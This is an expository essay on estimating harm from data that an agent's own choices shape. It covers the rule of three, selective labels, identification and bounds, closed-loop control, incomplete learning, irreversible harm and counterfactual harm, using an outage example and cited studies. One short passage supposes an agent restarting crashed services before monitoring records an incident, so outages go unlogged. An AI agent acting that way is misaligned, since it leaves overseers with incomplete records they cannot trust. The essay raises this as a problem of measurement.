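# Learning about harm from data that an acting agent itself shapes

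## How an agent's actions shape the evidence about harm

People and machines that repeatedly make the same kind of decision often judge its dangers from their own past results. A surgeon counts complications, a bank counts defaults, and a company that lets a software agent change its code counts outages. These counts can mislead because they depend partly on the decision-maker's own choices. For example, a bank never finds out whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid. Statisticians, economists and computer scientists have established a good deal about which estimates of harm remain reliable despite this problem.

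Suppose a software agent receives proposed changes to a running computer system and can apply each one itself or leave it to a person. The harm event, a yes-or-no outcome that someone has declared harmful, is an outage. Out of 1,000 proposals, the agent applies 300 and leaves 700, and none of the 300 causes an outage.

### What 300 changes without an outage show

A count of zero does not mean a probability of zero. Suppose that every change the agent applies has the same probability p of causing an outage, and that the changes are independent of one another. One change passes safely with probability 1 − p, and n changes all pass safely with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

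(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n, or 1% for 300 changes (0.99% without the approximation).

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons who were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths to use it. They applied it to published series of appendix and gallbladder removals in which no patient had died or lost a limb from a damaged blood vessel. The upper limits on the risk ranged from 4 to 120 in 1,000 operations.

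The limit is the worst case that still fits the data reasonably well, so it is a poor best guess. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes a newborn who tested positive for a metabolic disorder after about 13,000 babies had correctly tested negative. The rule of three caps the test's false-positive rate at 3/13,000. Using that cap as the actual rate gives a 1.8% chance that the child is ill, while using a rate that also draws on what medical experts knew about the test gives 5.3%. Assuming a high false-positive rate is cautious about the test, but it makes the illness seem less likely and so can lead to too little caution about the child.

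It also matters whether the changes are independent. If 40 of the 300 were copies of a single edit, they would all have the same outcome, and n would be nearer 261 than 300.

The larger difficulty is that the agent's 300 changes are not a random sample. Suppose the agent applied changes that looked routine and left those that looked risky. This is its policy, the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation. A policy may involve chance, and the probability that it takes a given action in a given situation is called that action's propensity. Here the propensity of applying a change is 1 if the change looks routine and 0 otherwise.

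So the 1% limit applies only to changes like the 300. The agent has no results of its own for changes like the 700, so n is zero and the rule of three gives no limit. People handled those 700 and may have caused some outages, but they first did whatever testing and rewriting they thought necessary. Their results therefore can't be used to tell what would have happened if the agent had applied the same changes unaltered. Statisticians would say that the data lack overlap, which requires every action being evaluated to have had a positive propensity in every relevant situation.

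Meta runs something close to this in practice. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that scores code changes for risk, lands many low-risk ones in the codebase without a human reviewer, and sends riskier ones to people. It has reviewed about 535,000 changes and landed about 332,000. Production incidents were one-fiftieth as common among the changes it reviewed as among the rest. The system picked the changes least likely to cause trouble, so one would expect few incidents among them whoever reviewed them, and the comparison doesn't show that automated review is fifty times safer than human review. The riskiness of a change is a confounder, something that influences both the action taken and the outcome. Adams and colleagues say that the comparison is not a causal estimate.

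### Three routes from action to evidence

An agent's actions can determine which outcomes are observed. In lending, the standard example, a lender observes repayment or default only if it makes the loan. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) and much other work call this situation selective labels. Outcomes can also go unobserved because people stop using a product. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, give the example of speech-recognition products that understand native speakers better than others. Non-native speakers give up on the product, which then collects almost only native speech, and the errors that made them leave disappear from the data.

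Selecting which cases to measure can hide the failure of a safeguard. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, considers a company that tests product changes offline, releases those with high scores, drops those with low scores, and runs experiments on real users only for those in between. The company then measures real outcomes only for the in-between changes, so if high scores stopped predicting good results, its experiments might look exactly as they did before.

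An agent's actions can change the outcomes it learns from. Pagan and colleagues note that a bank that thinks a borrower is risky may grant the loan at a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank sees whether each borrower defaults, but only at the rate it charged, so it cannot tell how the same borrowers would have fared at a lower rate. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) therefore treats such intervention effects as a separate problem from selective labels, where some outcomes are missing. When a published or deployed prediction affects the outcome it predicts, the effect is called performativity.

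This can also happen in the outage example. An agent that handles 300 routine changes may give people more time for the other 700, and so lower the outage rate among changes it never touched. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that their system may have altered the review queue in a similar way.

**Changing the records.** An agent might restart a crashed service within seconds, before the monitoring software opens an incident. Users then have an outage that is never recorded. With no outages recorded in a run of 300, the rule of three limits the recorded rate to 1%. If only half of all outages are recorded, the limit on the true rate is 2%. If nobody knows what share is recorded, the run sets no limit on the true rate.

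Meta's incident counts have gaps of a more ordinary kind. Engineers sometimes fix a fault without filing an incident, and when several changes land close together, it is hard to tell which one caused a fault. A system that reviews up to 25,000 changes a day is unlikely to make that easier. Records elsewhere may be much thinner. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers who work with AI coding agents, half of the 203 respondents required extra human review for high-risk changes, but only 41 logged or audited what the agents did. Propensities are hard to reconstruct later without a log of what an agent did and the options it passed over.

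### Three questions about harm

A clean record tempts people to answer one question with evidence that belongs to another.

*How much harm does the present policy do?* The 1% limit is an answer for the changes that the agent applies, provided that the records are complete and the mix of proposals stays the same. The overlap requirement is met because the data come from the policy being evaluated.

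To estimate how much harm an untried action would do, such as applying one of the 700, one can fit a model to the 300 and extrapolate, but the model's fit doesn't show whether the extrapolation is right. Suppose one model puts the risk of an outage at 0.2% for changes of any size, while another puts it at 0.2% up to fifty lines of code and has it climb steeply after that. If the agent has applied only changes of fifty lines or fewer, both models fit equally well. Manski (1992), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, makes the general point that data can expose a model that fails within the range they cover, but detecting failure outside that range requires new data.

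Whether the existing data can show how much harm a changed policy would do depends largely on the direction of the change. A stricter agent that applied only 200 of the 300 changes would stay within the data. There were no outages among those 200, so the upper limit on the outage rate is 1.5%, which is higher than before only because the sample is smaller. A bolder agent that applied all 300 changes and another 100 would be making a quarter of its changes where there are no data.

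Meta took a bolder step when it relaxed its threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues report that safety did not get worse. But their incident ratio covers all 535,000 reviewed changes, and they give no separate figure for those between the old threshold and the new one, so readers can't tell whether the newly allowed changes were riskier. The system also tightens and loosens as results come in. To qualify for automatic landing, a recipe for AI-written changes must, among other requirements, have had no incidents in the previous 60 days, and a recipe that has caused an incident can go on a permanent blocklist. This is adaptive data collection, which means gathering data with a policy that depends on earlier observations. As a result, a blocked recipe lands no more changes automatically, and nobody learns whether its incident was bad luck.

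Changing a policy may also change outcomes, and then adding up old results action by action gives the wrong total. *Algometrics* (2026), a study of forecasting in finance, compares predictors under the conditions that using each one creates. The predictor that does best on historical data gets worse as more people act on it, and past an adoption level of about 0.44 it is no longer the best. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), Liu, Raji and colleagues argue on similar grounds that institutions should evaluate a prediction system as a change of policy, because accurate predictions can leave the people concerned no better off.

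### What more data can and cannot do

If the agent continues with the same policy until it has seen a million proposals and applied 300,000 without causing an outage, the limit for the changes it applies falls from 1% to 0.001%. The limit falls because there is less sampling error, the uncertainty that comes from seeing a limited number of cases.

Now ask for the probability of an outage if the agent applied every proposal. It is an average over two groups:

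0.3 × (risk among changes the agent applies) + 0.7 × (risk among changes it leaves, if it applied them)

The data provide information only about the risk in the 30% group, so the risk in the 70% group could be anything from 0 to 1.

| Proposals | Applied, with no outage | 95% limit for changes the agent applies | 95% limit if it applied everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 | 1% | 70.3% |
| 100,000 | 30,000 | 0.01% | 70.003% |
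| 1,000,000 | 300,000 | 0.001% | 70.0003% |

A quantity is identifiable if the distribution of the data and the stated assumptions fix it uniquely, so that unlimited data would reveal it. The risk among changes the agent applies is identifiable, but the risk of applying every proposed change is not. In 1949 the economist Tjalling Koopmans separated identification from the problem of limited data by supposing that the researcher already knew the full distribution of the observations and asking what would still be in doubt. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) recounts this history and gives the formula behind the table. The values still in doubt form the identified set, which contains every value that fits the distribution of the data and the assumptions. In the outage example, with unlimited data and no observed outages, the identified set for the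 risk of applying every change runs from 0 to 0.7. Its width is the share of proposals for which the outcome of applying is missing.

A bound can therefore be correct but useless. A valid bound holds for the true value with at least the stated probability. "At most 100%" is valid for any risk, and in the endless-data case so is "at most 90%". "At most 70%" is also sharp, meaning it is the narrowest limit the data distribution and the assumptions allow. A sharp bound is not necessarily tight, meaning close to the true value. If the true risk of applying everything is 2%, a limit of 70% is sharp but far from tight, and an operator who would switch the agent off at a 5% risk can't use it to decide whether to do so.

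A bound that isn't sharp can still be useful. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, points out that wider bounds are often easier to compute and are sometimes enough, for instance when the only question is whether a policy does more good than harm.

To get well below 70%, the operator needs either more assumptions or a different kind of data. The strongest assumption is that the other 700 changes would have gone as well as the 300 the agent made. This gives a single figure, but it is hard to believe about changes the agent skipped because they looked risky. Manski calls this trade-off the "Law of Decreasing Credibility", because stronger assumptions make the conclusion less credible.

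Milder assumptions can still narrow the range considerably. In his example, the records of three doctors taken separately put the survival probability of their patients between 0.4 and 0.7, between 0.2 and 0.6, and between 0.5 and 1. If we assume that the probability is the same for all three groups, it must lie between 0.5 and 0.6, and the first doctor's records do not affect that result even though they give the narrowest range on their own.

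The agent can get different data by changing its policy so that overlap holds. Suppose it applies a random 5% of the changes it would otherwise leave, 35 out of the 700, and none causes an outage. The upper limit on the outage rate for those 700 changes drops from 100% to about 8%, and the limit for applying everything drops from 70% to about 6% (at 90% confidence, since two 95% limits must both hold). For product releases, Schultzberg similarly recommends running experiments on a random fraction of the changes that the gate would have released unchecked.

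The 35 changes must be chosen at random. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that a decision-maker such as a judge may act on information that was never recorded, and the same selection problem would return if the agent picked 35 changes it considered probably harmless. Random choice prevents this, but somebody has to bear the risk. If the true outage rate among the changes the agent used to leave is 10%, the operator should expect three or four outages from those 35.

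## Proofs that some harms cannot be learned from an agent's own data

The agent that applied 300 routine changes and did not apply 700 others has no outcomes for the 700. A short proof shows that no method can work out those outcomes from the 300, and most impossibility results about learning harm are versions of this proof.

### Two worlds with the same data

In two hypothetical worlds, A and B, routine-looking changes never cause an outage. Risky-looking changes are also harmless in world A, but every one of them would cause an outage in world B. The agent follows the same policy in both worlds and never applies a risky-looking change.

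Its record grows by one proposal at a time, and each step contributes three factors to the probability of the whole record:

(chance that this proposal arrives) × (chance that the agent picks this action) × (chance of this outcome, given the proposal and the action)

The first factor is the same in both worlds because the proposals arrive in the same way. The second is the same because the agent's choice depends only on the proposal and the record so far. The outcome factor differs only when the agent applies a risky-looking change, which it never does. Every possible record therefore has the same probability in world A as in world B.

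An estimate of harm uses only the record and perhaps some random numbers, so it comes out the same way in both worlds. For the risky-looking changes, an estimate of 0% is wrong in world B, 100% is wrong in world A, and 50% is off by 50 percentage points in both.

Upper limits have the same problem. A valid 95% limit must be 100% in at least 95% of runs in world B. It must then be 100% just as often in world A, where the true risk is zero. Adjusting the policy after every outcome doesn't help, because the agent still bases its choices on the record alone.

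If the agent takes the action very rarely, that helps only a little. The two worlds produce the same records until the agent first applies a risky-looking change. If there is a 2% chance that it ever does so, the probability of any given answer can differ between the worlds by at most two percentage points. The limit must then still be 100% in at least 93% of runs in world A.

The proof holds only if both worlds are possible. Someone who can rule out world B can conclude that the changes are safe, but the grounds for ruling it out must come from outside the agent's record.

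### A controller that hides what it controls

An agent can also act constantly without learning what its actions do. Control engineers face this problem when they try to work out how a machine behaves from data recorded while an automatic controller was running it.

Let y(t) be the number of degrees by which a tank is above its target temperature at time t, and let u(t) be the adjustment to its heater. Suppose that

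y(t) = a·y(t−1) + b·u(t−1) + noise

Here a is the share of a deviation that would persist if nobody intervened, and b is the strength of the heater. The controller turns the heater down in proportion to the deviation, so u = −k·y. Substituting this into the equation gives

y(t) = (a − bk)·y(t−1) + noise

The engineer can learn a − bk from the data, but nothing more about a and b. When k = 1, this value is 0.4 both for a tank with a = 0.9 and b = 0.5 and for a tank with a = 1.4 and b = 1.0. The two tanks produce the same pattern of temperatures and heater settings, however long the engineer watches.

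The difference matters if someone switches the controller off. A deviation would then shrink by 10% per step in the first tank but grow by 40% per step in the second, reaching almost thirty times its original size after ten steps.

A second value of k distinguishes the two tanks. At k = 0.5, the first gives 0.9 − 0.25 = 0.65 and the second gives 1.4 − 0.5 = 0.9. An engineer who has measured 0.4 at k = 1 and 0.65 at k = 0.5 can subtract one equation from the other to get 0.5b = 0.25, so b = 0.5 and a = 0.9.

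The engineer can also leave k at 1 and add a small random input d to the heater. The equation becomes

y(t) = 0.4·y(t−1) + b·d(t−1) + noise

Because d is independent of everything else, one extra unit of d changes the next reading by b on average. This change is 0.5 degrees in the first tank and 1 degree in the second, and a can then be calculated as 0.4 + b. The random input serves the same purpose as applying a random 5% of the changes that the software agent would otherwise leave unapplied.

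Hu, Zachariah and colleagues (2025) prove in *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems* that ordinary operation is informative enough to identify a widely used class of linear models if the controller is complex enough, or the delays long enough, relative to the system. For example, if the tank's heater responded to the previous reading instead of the current one, the equation would be y(t) = a·y(t−1) − bk·y(t−2) + noise, and a and b would have separate effects.

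Hu and colleagues prove that a sufficiently varied random input is enough to measure a system's unknown quantities when ordinary operation isn't. They also limit how far this input may push the system off course. But how far it pushes the system depends on those unknown quantities, so early in the experiment the limits rest on rough estimates.

It may also be possible to learn the one quantity that matters without learning the rest of the system. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (Anantharaman, Gonzalez Rojas and colleagues, 2025) studies heat exchangers that gradually clog with deposits. The controller makes up for the clogging by raising the temperature of the hot inflow, which hides the fault from anyone who watches only the regulated outflow. The paper shows that the data are not enough to identify the complete system, but are enough to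 identify how well the exchanger still transfers heat if the physical constants are known and the controller is simple.

### Why a rational agent may stop experimenting

An agent that could experiment may have good reason not to. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, studied a seller who doesn't know how demand depends on price. A "bandit" problem is a repeated choice among options whose payoffs one learns by trying them. Rothschild showed that a seller who chooses optimally among a finite number of prices may never find out which price is best. Economists call this incomplete learning. Loginova and Taylor (2006) explain in *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* that it happens because experiments cost the seller profit.

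Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give a numerical example with two options. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, with an even chance that the date never comes. The agent values each step's reward 10% less than the previous step's. At the start, trying the uncertain option once is worth 0.5875 on average, compared with 0.5 for never trying it.

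Now suppose the agent tries the uncertain option at step 100 and gets no reward. The probability that the option will never yield any rises to 102/103, and another try is worth at most about 0.455. The agent is right to stop, but there is still about a 1% chance that it has given up an option that would have yielded twice as much reward forever.

Overestimates of harm tend to last longer than underestimates. An agent that underestimates an action's harm keeps taking the action and sees the results, while an agent that overestimates the harm avoids the action and gets no results that could correct the mistake. For example, Meta's system blocks recipes for code changes after an incident, and a blocked recipe produces no new results that could show its harm was overestimated.

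Learning can also stop while the agent keeps acting. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, consider a seller who knows that one of two demand curves is correct. At price p, the probability of a sale is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p. At a price of 1 both curves give 50%, so the seller can't learn which curve is correct from a sale or a refusal.

Suppose the seller gives the second curve a probability of two thirds. Averaging the curves gives a sale probability of 1 − 0.5p, and the price that maximises expected revenue is exactly 1. The seller learns nothing by charging 1, so keeps charging it. Revenue is 0.50 per customer, while the best price would earn about 0.54 under the first curve and 0.53 under the second. The loss is small here, but the seller will never discover it, however many customers it serves at this price.

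That seller looks only one sale ahead. *Some People Never Learn, Rationally* (Loertscher and McLennan, 2012) proves that a decision-maker who gives the future some weight can fall into the same trap, though the proof covers only small weights. As beliefs approach the point where the best action is uninformative, the actions become less informative, so the beliefs move less and are unlikely to escape it.

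*Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) considers a series of agents, each of which inherits the earlier data, controls a short run of decisions and does what is best for that run. For any fixed run length, there is still typically a positive probability that the series as a whole fails to learn.

A small change in behavior can be enough to keep an agent learning or to restart its learning. Harrison and colleagues show that a seller who always keeps some distance from the uninformative price finds the right demand curve exponentially fast. *Learning to bid and bundle* (2026) describes an agent that buys online advertising and stops learning once it bids zero, because it then gets no informative clicks. A single positive bid is enough to restart learning.

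### Harm that cannot be undone

Some trials can do damage that no later success makes up for. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) reduces the difficulty to the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which an agent has two actions. One leads to high reward for ever and the other to low reward for ever, and the agent doesn't know which is which.

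The two worlds differ only in which action leads to which outcome. If the agent picks the first action with probability p, it goes to Hell with probability 1 − p in one world and p in the other. At least one of these probabilities is 50% or more. The agent can tell which world it is in after one step, but by then the information is useless.

In practice, an agent can often decline to act. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) study how much this helps. In each round, their agent sees an input and either abstains, which gives a reward of 0 and reveals nothing, or commits to a policy it already has. The reward for committing is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative.

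The origin represents a completely familiar input, where committing has a positive expected reward, and distance from the origin measures unfamiliarity. The expected reward for committing can change by at most L per unit of distance. Regret is the total shortfall in reward compared with making the best choice in every round, and learning succeeds if the average regret per round goes to zero.

The first theorem concerns agents that explore without caution. Suppose very unfamiliar inputs are so common that the average distance is infinite, as happens, for example, when the chance of a distance above R falls only as fast as 1/R. If the reward for committing is 1 − L × distance, an agent that always commits in the first round has an expected regret of at least L × (average distance) − 1, which is infinite.

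Abstaining for a fixed number of rounds first doesn't help, and neither does committing with a fixed probability. Many standard algorithms begin by trying every option once, so the theorem applies to them. However, the infinite regret depends on the average distance being infinite. If the average distance is finite, the expected loss from a careless first step is also finite in this model, though it may be very large.

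The second theorem shows that caution can fail as well. Suppose the run lasts T rounds and every input lies at distance T from the origin. Committing always gives a reward of 1 in the good world, but in the bad world it gives 1 − L × distance, which is 1 − LT for these inputs. Both worlds satisfy the smoothness condition and agree at the origin, and the agent gets no information until it commits.

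Suppose the good and bad worlds are equally likely. An agent that never commits gives up T in the good world, so its expected regret is T/2. An agent that commits even once loses LT − 1 on that round in the bad world, so its expected regret is at least (LT − 1)/2. With L = 0.1 and T = 1,000, the expected regret is 500 for the first agent and at least 49.5 for the second. For a run ten times as long, these values are 5,000 and 499.5, so the average regret per round doesn't go to zero in either case.

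The construction is somewhat artificial, because the inputs become less familiar as the planned run gets longer. Liaw and Plaut have an algorithm that succeeds when the inputs are instead independent draws from one fixed distribution. It abstains on very unfamiliar inputs, and elsewhere it commits until the results show that committing is harmful. It requires that abstaining is safe, that committing is beneficial at the origin, and that L and the noise level are known.

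Even then, the guarantee is weak for runs of ordinary length. For inputs described by a single number, the main term of the regret bound grows as T^(2/3) × (ln T)². With all constants set to 1, this term is about 1.9 million for a run of a million rounds, while an agent that always abstains has a regret of at most one million. The term falls below the maximum regret of always abstaining only after about 24 million rounds.

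Liaw and Plaut acknowledge a further limitation. Their model assumes that a long enough run can make up for any single loss, which suits financial losses better than deaths.

If the harm event is a broken rule, the agent may have to avoid it in every round. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2024) gives the agent an initial set of actions known to be safe and lets it add others once the data show they are safe. The paper then describes when the agent can no longer add actions.

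Suppose the agent knows exactly how well every action in its safe set satisfies the rule, but for each action outside the set, some version of the rule fits this knowledge and forbids that action. If the agent must obey the rule whichever version is true, it can never leave the set. If the best action inside the set is worse by c than the best safe action overall, the agent loses at least c per round, or at least cT over T rounds.

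In their simplest example, the rule is that f·a, a weighted sum of the components of the action a, must not exceed zero. The weights f are unknown, and the only action known to be safe is a = 0. Since f·0 is zero for every f, the agent learns nothing about the weights by taking that action. In the outage example, the equivalent is an agent that may submit only empty changes.

The agent gets stuck because it is allowed no violations at all. Sridharan and Yoo also show that the agent can learn by sometimes breaking the rule, under standard assumptions and without any condition on the safe set, if the total amount of violation only has to grow more slowly than the number of rounds.

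### The agent that must try everything

The proofs so far show what an agent fails to learn if it avoids an action. Cohen and colleagues instead ask what an agent must do if its designers require it to eventually learn to behave optimally.

Cohen and colleagues call an agent asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, its expected future reward approaches the best still achievable from its current position. By this definition, an agent that has fallen into a trap counts as optimal once it does as well as any agent could in the trap. They also assume "No Heaven", meaning that no course of action in the real environment leads to nearly maximal reward forever.

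Take any sequence of actions that a computer could specify and any recognisable situation that keeps coming up. Suppose the agent tries the sequence in that situation nine times and never again. A second environment could match the real one until the tenth try, then give maximal reward forever. The agent never makes the tenth try, so it sees the same data in both environments.

In the second environment, the agent keeps passing up a perfect future, so it isn't asymptotically optimal there, which contradicts the starting assumption. The same reasoning works for any other finite number of tries, so the agent must try every such sequence infinitely often.

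Some of those sequences may destroy the agent. If each try has at least a probability ε of doing so, the chance of surviving N separate tries is at most (1 − ε)ᴺ, which goes to zero as N grows. With ε = 0.1%, the chance of surviving 3,000 tries is at most about 5%. The agent is eventually destroyed unless it first loses the ability to cause its own destruction, which Cohen and colleagues call being incapacitated. A weaker definition, which requires optimal behaviour only on average over time, leads to nearly the same result.

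The result depends on requiring the agent to succeed in every computable environment, including absurd ones in which the tenth repetition of a pointless act brings paradise. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, an idea he never tested and so never ruled out. An agent that weighs such possibilities by their probability can stop experimenting, as in the researchers' example with the uncertain option. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable, although it leaves the agent's learning incomplete.

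### What the proofs leave open

Each proof relies on a second world that fits the agent's data, so the proof no longer applies if prior knowledge rules that world out. If the manufacturer of the tank's heater guarantees that b is 0.5, one value of k is enough to show that a is 0.9. This conclusion depends on the guarantee being correct. If b is really 1.0, the temperature data will look exactly the same, so the agent can't use it to detect the error.

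Smoothness assumptions exclude worlds in which a small step away from familiar actions leads to disaster. Some algorithms use these assumptions to extend a safe region gradually. In the second theorem of Liaw and Plaut, smoothness doesn't help because every input is far away. The limit L is also an assumption about places where the agent hasn't acted, so the agent's own data can't confirm it there.

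Outside help gives the agent information that its own actions didn't produce. Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent with a mentor can come close to the mentor's performance while asking for help less and less often. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) proves that the total chance of catastrophe can go to zero. Both results depend on what the mentor knows. Cohen and colleagues point out that a human mentor may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions merely because it is complex and unfamiliar, and might not recognise the danger if the agent proposed that sequence.

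If the agent deliberately acts at random some of the time, the two worlds produce different data. This solves the tank problem and can get the seller unstuck from a price of 1. It works when people can tolerate the harm that the trials may cause, such as a few degrees of temperature or three or four outages. In the Heaven or Hell problem, an agent that chooses at random still has a 50% chance of ending up in Hell.

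## Bounds on how many people an action harms

Data that can't determine how much harm an action would do may still give upper and lower bounds on it. In the outage example with unlimited data, the bounds for applying every change were 0 and 70%, because none of the applied changes had failed. The calculation is much the same when some harm has occurred.

### Worst-case limits

A hospital gives a drug to 20% of the patients who have a certain illness, and 5% of those who take it have a stroke. The hospital wants to know how common strokes would be if every patient took the drug. Patients who took it and had a stroke make up 0.2 × 5% = 1% of the total. The other 80% never took it. If none of them would have had a stroke on the drug, the overall rate would be 1%, and if all of them would have, it would be 81%. In general,

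P(action and harm) ≤ harm rate if everyone got the action ≤ P(action and harm) + P(no action)

Manski published these bounds in 1990, and *Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Alvarez and Ferrando, 2026) restates them for each stage of a longer treatment. As in the outage example, the bounds are sharp, and more data of the same kind would not narrow them.

The hospital may know something about why the 80% went without the drug. If doctors withheld it from patients who seemed likely to react badly, those patients would have had a stroke rate of at least 5% on it. The lower limit then rises to 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 5% = 5%, while the upper limit stays at 81%. But if doctors saved the drug for the sickest patients, the others would probably have had a stroke rate of at most 5% on it, and the range would be 1% to 5%. The records are the same in both cases, so the choice between these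 ranges depends entirely on what one believes about how the doctors decided whom to treat.

*Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) points out that worst-case limits also can't show that one action is safer than another. Suppose 10% of the patients without the drug had a stroke. If nobody took the drug, the stroke rate would be between 8% and 28%. Giving it to everyone instead could therefore lower the rate by as much as 27 percentage points or raise it by as much as 73. For a yes-or-no harm, this range is always 100 points wide and includes zero. Further assumptions can narrow it. For doses and other treatments that vary by degree, *Sharp Bounds on Continuous Treatment Effects under Unobserved Confounding* (2026) derives sharp limits by assuming that outcomes and treatment choices change gradually with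 the dose.

### Counting the people a change would hurt

Some people who come to harm under an action would have come to the same harm anyway, so the harm rate does not measure how many people the action harmed. Counterfactual harm means that a person comes to harm under the action but would not have under the alternative. In *What's the Harm?*, Kallus (2022) calls the share of people harmed in this way the "fraction negatively affected".

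Even a perfect randomised experiment usually can't reveal this share. Imagine a huge trial in which 30% of people come to harm on a new treatment and 20% on the old one. Each participant gets only one treatment, so nobody ever sees both outcomes for the same person. Two very different populations would produce these results:

| Out of 100 people | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm under both treatments | 20 | 0 |
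| Harm under the new treatment only | 10 | 30 |
| Harm under the old treatment only | 0 | 20 |
| Harm under neither | 70 | 50 |

Switching everyone to the new treatment hurts 10 people and spares none in the first population. It hurts 30 and spares 20 in the second. The trial shows only the number hurt minus the number spared, which is 10 in both populations.

These two populations are the extremes. Everyone who comes to harm on the new treatment either would have come to harm on the old one too or is hurt by the switch, and these two groups together make up 30%. The first group can't exceed 20%, the old treatment's total, so the switch hurts at least 10%. The first group could also be empty, in which case the switch hurts 30%. If p₁ is the harm rate under the new treatment and p₀ the rate under the old, the limits are

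max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ share hurt by the switch ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀)

The term 1 − p₀ appears because the switch can hurt only people who would have been fine on the old treatment. Statisticians call these the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds.

Knowing more about the participants can narrow the range. Suppose half the population is younger and half is older. Among the younger people, the harm rate is 60% on the new treatment and 0% on the old. Among the older people, it is 0% on the new treatment and 40% on the old. The averages are still 30% on the new treatment and 20% on the old. But no younger person would have been harmed on the old treatment, so the switch harms exactly 60% of them. It harms none of the older people, since none of them are harmed on the new treatment. The overall share is therefore exactly 30%, the top of the earlier range. A better plan would be to switch only the older people, since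 nobody would then be harmed.

That example gives an exact share because each group has a treatment whose outcome is certain. Kallus proves that an experiment identifies the share hurt by a complete switch only if practically everyone, given their recorded characteristics, has such a treatment. With less extreme rates of 50% and 10% in one group and 10% and 30% in the other, the overall averages are again 30% and 20%. The share hurt is then between 40% and 50% in the first group and between 0 and 10% in the second, which puts the overall share between 20% and 30%.

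Kallus shows that working out the limits for each set of characteristics and then averaging them gives sharp bounds. In his simulation, the range runs from 0 to 50% when the recorded characteristics predict nothing, and shrinks to a single value of 25% as they become more predictive.

Real data add sampling error, and harm rates are hard to estimate for every combination of characteristics. Kallus's estimator still gives valid limits after some of the resulting mistakes. The upper limit for each combination is the smaller of two numbers. An analyst who misjudges which one is smaller uses the larger, so the upper limit is too high but still valid. The same kind of mistake makes the lower limit too low. In a randomised experiment, where the analyst knows the propensities, a poor model of the outcomes may therefore widen the range but, given a large sample, should not make it wrong.

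Kallus applied the method to an experiment with unemployed people in France, treating failure to find a job within six months as the harm. Moving people from privately run to publicly run job counselling slightly improved the average result. The lower limit on the share of people harmed was zero when calculated without data on personal characteristics. Adding those data raised it above zero, even after allowing for sampling error, so the move would leave some people without a job they would otherwise have found in that time.

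This doesn't mean the method can identify those people. Kallus notes that the lower limit comes from the people whose characteristics predict a worse average result after the change. An analyst could get the same warning by comparing average results within groups, a point that critics of counterfactual harm emphasize.

### Whether counterfactual harm is the right measure

Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl argue that good treatment decisions require reasoning about individual counterfactuals. In *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) defend an alternative they call interventionist harm, under which a treatment is harmful if people with the patient's known characteristics do worse on average with it than without it. An experiment can measure both averages.

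Mueller and Pearl support their view with the example of a hypothetical drug for a deadly disease. In a trial, the drug cuts deaths among men by 28 percentage points, so a comparison of averages favours it. They then add data on men who chose for themselves whether to take it, and conclude that 21% of men would die if they took the drug but live if they didn't.

Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, rework the example. Their figures imply that 70 out of 100 men would choose the drug. If all 100 took it, 51 would die; if none did, 79 would die; and if each man chose for himself, 30 would die. The drug would kill any man who dies when everyone takes it but lives when everyone chooses, and there are at least 51 − 30 = 21 such men.

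But the same data also show harm in a comparison of averages. Among men who choose the drug, 30% die. They make up 70% of the men who get it in the trial, where the overall death rate on the drug is 51%. The death rate x among the trial's reluctant takers must therefore satisfy

0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × x = 51%

which gives x = 100%. Only 30% of these men would die without the drug. So the drug is deadly for men who would refuse it, and a doctor can find out who they are by asking.

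Sarvet and Stensrud prove that this agreement is general. If the trial patients and those who choose for themselves come from the same population, the data imply some counterfactual harm exactly when they imply interventionist harm in at least one group defined by what the patients would choose. The same is true of trial data alone. This is a strong answer to the claim that only counterfactual reasoning can detect such harm, but it doesn't settle how much harm there might be. Someone who wants to know whether a switch could hurt 30% of people still needs the upper limit.

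The two approaches can also recommend different treatments when harm caused counts for more than harm prevented. Suppose a new treatment lowers the death rate from 30% to 20%. It might save 10% of patients and kill none, or save 30% and kill 20%. If each death caused counts twice, the first case is a net gain of 10 points and the second is a net loss of 10 (30 − 2 × 20 = −10). Both cases would produce the same death rates in a trial, so trial data can't show which one is true. In the second case, this weighting also means rejecting the new treatment even though it leaves more people alive.

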